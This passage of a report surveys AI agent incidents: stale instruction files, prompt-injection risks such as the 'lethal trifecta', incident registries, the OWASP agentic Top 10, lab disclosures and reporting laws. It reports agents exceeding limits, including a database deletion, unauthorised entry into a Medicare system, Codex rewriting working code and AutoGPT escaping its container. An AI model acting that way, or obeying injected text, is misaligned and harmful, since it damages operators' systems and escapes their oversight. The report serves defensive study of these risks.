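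An agent might notice that an instruction is outdated and still follow it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small software projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two runs, and in 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

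Xu and Wu trace this to training against prompt injection, which teaches models to rank instructions above anything a tool returns. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction, but it receives the code as output from a file-reading tool. The training that protects the agent from attackers therefore also makes it rank an old rule in the instruction file above newer facts in the code.

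A single added sentence largely solved the problem in these experiments. It told agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every run passed its tests. However, in all 40 projects the file was wrong and the code was right. After an accident, the file is often right and the code wrong, because the team has written a new rule that thousands of lines of old code still break. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence might then copy the old mistake. A team that adopts the sentence should exempt safety rules from it, or correct the old code when it writes the rule.

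Stale files are common. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which nearly three-quarters of the files that configure AI tools had never changed since they were added. Of the 100 files that dos Santos and colleagues examined, 24 had never changed, although developers had kept working on all of those projects. Another 16 contained instructions that contradicted each other. One gave two different folders for new components. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules, and recommends keeping the file under 200 lines. Of the 16 contradictory files, 13 were longer than that.

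Files grow because people add a line after each mistake and nothing prompts them to remove one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every rule have an owner, a reason, a failure it should prevent, an event that triggers a review, and a condition for deleting it. The stock manager could own the sentence about cartons, and the reason could be the $39,060 order. Any change to the warehouse system would trigger a review, and the shop could delete the sentence once the file itself states the unit. Recording these details takes a few minutes per rule, which also discourages people from adding unnecessary rules.

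### How lessons reach other companies

Engineering posts, like those by Stripe and OpenAI, mostly describe systems that succeeded. An open specification is easier to reuse than a post. OpenAI published the rules Symphony uses to claim tickets, so another company can adopt them before two of its own agents take the same job. But a specification may give a rule without describing the accident that led to it, so a company that adopts the rule can't easily judge whether it can safely drop it later.

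Forums can be faster than either. The Railway customer who lost a volume eleven days before the PocketOS accident described the loss in a public thread. To learn from it, another business would have had to read the thread and realise that its own agent could reach a similar token.

Some lessons have to spread within hours. In March 2026, attackers published compromised versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. The versions were available for three hours, and people downloaded them nearly 47,000 times, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. A postmortem published a month later can't protect anyone from an attack that fast. An operator could have avoided the compromised versions by waiting a few days before installing any new version, although this would also delay urgent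 security fixes.

Lessons may spread best when they fit in a sentence. The programmer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to read private data, read text from strangers and send messages out. A single instruction injected into that text can make the agent leak the data. Meta turned this into its "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent may combine any two of these abilities unsupervised but needs a person's approval to combine all three.

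The kettle shop's refund agent has all three, so under Meta's rule a person would have to be involved in every refund that needs a reply. Restricting the agent's emails to the address on the order would remove most of the risk with less work. A slogan can help a shop notice the risk, but it isn't detailed enough to show which fix is best.

### Incident databases

Two public collections, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, gather reports about all kinds of AI, mostly from the press. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports that in June 2026 AIAAIC held 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database held 1,505. Neither was designed for agents, so the researchers had to find relevant cases by searching for the names of 98 agent products and for words such as "bot". They found 979 candidates and kept 695 after removing duplicates and cases that did not fit.

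*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower collection. It contains 487 records, drawn from 602 candidates in 17 kinds of source after duplicates were merged. Each record has a link, a supporting quotation, and labels for what the agent did and how the case became public. The registry also separates real harm from demonstrations.

| How the case became public | Records | Records with real harm |
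|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that a researcher or company disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the registry therefore describes what could go wrong. These entries are useful for designing tests, but readers could easily mistake them for a count of accidents. The registry also showed a gap in existing tests. InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 security tests for agents, contains only attacks, so an agent could pass every test and still delete a database on its own initiative.

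The counts depend heavily on who publishes. In the registry's main group of 336 cases, 75 came from one independent research site, and none of those involved real harm. Companies that disclose a lot also look worse than those that disclose nothing. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to rank vendors or estimate risk. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they acknowledge.

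MITRE ATLAS, run by an American non-profit, catalogues methods of attacking AI systems rather than individual events. A security team can use it to name attacks the same way other teams do, and to check which methods it has never tested its defences against. But it is of little help with the 92 failures in the registry that had no attacker. Kumar and colleagues link their records to ATLAS only where an entry fits.

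### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

The best-known attempt to turn incidents into shared guidance is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose earlier lists many web developers already use, released it in December 2025. The list followed more than a year of work by over 100 contributors from security companies, cloud providers, research groups and businesses that use agents. Its review board included experts from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Alan Turing Institute.

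At its launch, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) described the risks as the experience of early adopters and named an incident for six of the ten. For the other four, the table uses invented examples from Sotiropoulos's 2026 talk in *Agentic Security*.

| Category | What goes wrong | Incident or example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's goal | EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
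| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent gains access it shouldn't have | Invented: a powerful token leaks to a less trusted agent, which deletes a repository |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, skill or model from outside is hostile | An exploit of GitHub's MCP server |
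| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs unsafe code | AutoGPT ran a script from an attacker's web page and escaped its container |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information affects later work | An attack on Gemini's long-term memory |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Invented: a fake agent joins a group by copying another's description |
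| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | Invented: a false alarm leads security agents to shut down a network |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person trusts a wrong or deceptive answer | Invented: an agent says a fraudulent payment has passed its checks, and an employee approves it |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent acts harmfully outside its purpose | The Replit agent's deletion of a live database |

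The incidents are weaker evidence than the launch suggested. Kumar and colleagues classify EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. The AutoGPT case also came from a security company. The risks may still be real, but a shop deciding where to spend its first $1,000 can't tell from the list which category costs businesses the most.

The categories also overlap. When Kumar and colleagues sorted 451 records into them, the average record fit more than two. Help Net Security reports that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories. The label can affect how people respond to an incident. If the Replit accident is classed under "rogue agents", it looks like a problem with the model's character, and the obvious response is a better model. The 2026 edition of OWASP's report on agent security more usefully treats it as a permissions problem, which an attacker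 could also have exploited.

OWASP also publishes quarterly round-ups of incidents, and it sorted those from July to September 2026 by the list's ten categories. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help operators inspect and control agents while they run. It also published a guide that links its advice to other security frameworks. The list is also used in finance, where FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, part of a framework for managing AI, links to six of the ten categories.

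In August 2026, OWASP also updated its separate list of risks for language models, this time comparing experts' rankings with thousands of recorded incidents. Experts ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but it would have missed the top ten based on the number of incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

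That is plausible, and victims may also fail to notice an injection. But the same argument could justify a high ranking for any risk with few recorded cases. Many of OWASP's contributors and sponsors sell protection against these attacks, which is another reason to want better evidence. The ranking matches the records much more closely for "excessive agency", when a system has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, which rose from sixth place to third. A small business could reasonably start with this risk, since cutting an agent's permissions also reduces the harm from a successful injection.

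### What the AI laboratories disclose

AI companies have records of far more agent runs than any database does. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, *Fortune* reported. It had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for more, according to Reuters. OpenAI began the review after its models accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It considers that incident the most severe it has found.

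The nineteen cases are hard to compare with the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI informed privately, because one case can affect many organisations. Still, the public can probably learn the details of only some of what OpenAI told them. Anthropic's October report instead groups incidents by the kind of behaviour involved, which makes it easier for another company to look for the same behaviour in its own logs, but harder to count the incidents.

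For their disclosures, both companies searched their own records, decided what counted as an incident and judged how serious each one was. Outsiders can check the cases that left traces on someone else's server, but not whether the companies missed any others.

OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover the Medicare breach, then another 10 to 40 days to tell the agency, depending on when in August it found out. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay. The second depends on how quickly a company confirms what happened and finds the right person to tell, so operators can prepare a contact list and a draft message in advance. During both delays, the agency did not know it had a weakness that someone else could also have used.

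### What the law requires

Help Net Security reports that OWASP tracks 42 legal instruments in ten jurisdictions. Help Net Security also gives the deadlines for the first two EU laws and both American laws in the table. None of the duties below applies to every mistake an agent makes.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | Financial firms, after a major technology incident | Their financial regulator | 4 hours |
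| NIS2 (EU) | Organisations in important sectors such as energy and health | The national cybersecurity authority or response team | 24 hours for an early warning |
| GDPR (EU) | The organisation responsible for personal data, after a breach | The data protection authority | 72 hours |
| AI Act (EU) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, after a serious incident | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
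| SB 53 (California) | Large developers of frontier models, after a critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of frontier models, after a safety incident | State authorities | 72 hours |
| Privacy Act (Australia) | The organisation holding personal data, after a breach likely to cause serious harm | The privacy regulator and the people affected | As soon as practicable |

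Reporting deadlines generally run from when an organisation learns of an incident or classifies it as serious, so a company that rarely checks its logs can meet every deadline and still report an incident months after it happened. DORA's four-hour deadline, for example, starts when a firm decides the incident is major.

These laws don't seem to cover the Medicare breach. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, but the agent read program files and created a small test file. The Australian duty applies to the organisation that holds the personal data, but the agency didn't know about the break-in, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. A law requiring companies to tell the owner of any system their agents enter without permission would cover such a case.

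An ordinary operator has even fewer reporting duties. If the kettle shop's support agent emails customer records to a stranger, data protection law may require the shop to report it. If its agents order 1,760 too many kettles or pay the same refund twice, only the shop loses money, and none of the laws in the table would normally require it to tell anyone.

### What the records leave out

Near misses are the largest gap. If a payment limit stops a $39,060 order, nobody loses money and the press doesn't cover it, yet the case shows how the agents failed and which limit worked. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists how to treat near misses as an unsettled question, along with whether to count a recurring failure once or many times. Public reports also seldom describe the safeguards involved. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources did not establish whether a safeguard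 had worked or failed, so operators can't use those records to compare different kinds of safeguards.

Like the GitHub reports, the public databases don't record total use, so operators can't calculate a failure rate from either. Model providers could publish total use by type of work without naming customers. Even rough totals would help operators interpret the number of accidents.

Other failures never become public because a supplier restores the data or pays compensation and both sides move on. When a company does describe a failure, outsiders often can't check its account. Amazon, for example, has not released its postmortem of the outage involving Kiro. Kumar and colleagues required a quotation for every record, but they point out that a quotation proves only that the source made the claim.

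They compare their registry with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary safety reports. NASA combines several reports of the same event into one record and states that its totals can't be used to tell how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common. Its example suggests that reports can still be useful as long as nobody uses them to estimate a failure rate. A similar system for agents would need people to report mistakes that no one else had noticed. Companies have little reason to do that while each report makes them look less safe than competitors that report nothing.

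An operator can keep better records of its own without waiting for such a system. If the kettle shop pays 24,000 refunds a year, finds six wrong ones and logs 40 more that a limit stopped, then about one refund in 4,000 went wrong despite the limits, and about one in 520 would have without them. The shop will have missed some errors, so both rates are minimums, but they are based on a count of attempts, which the public databases lack.
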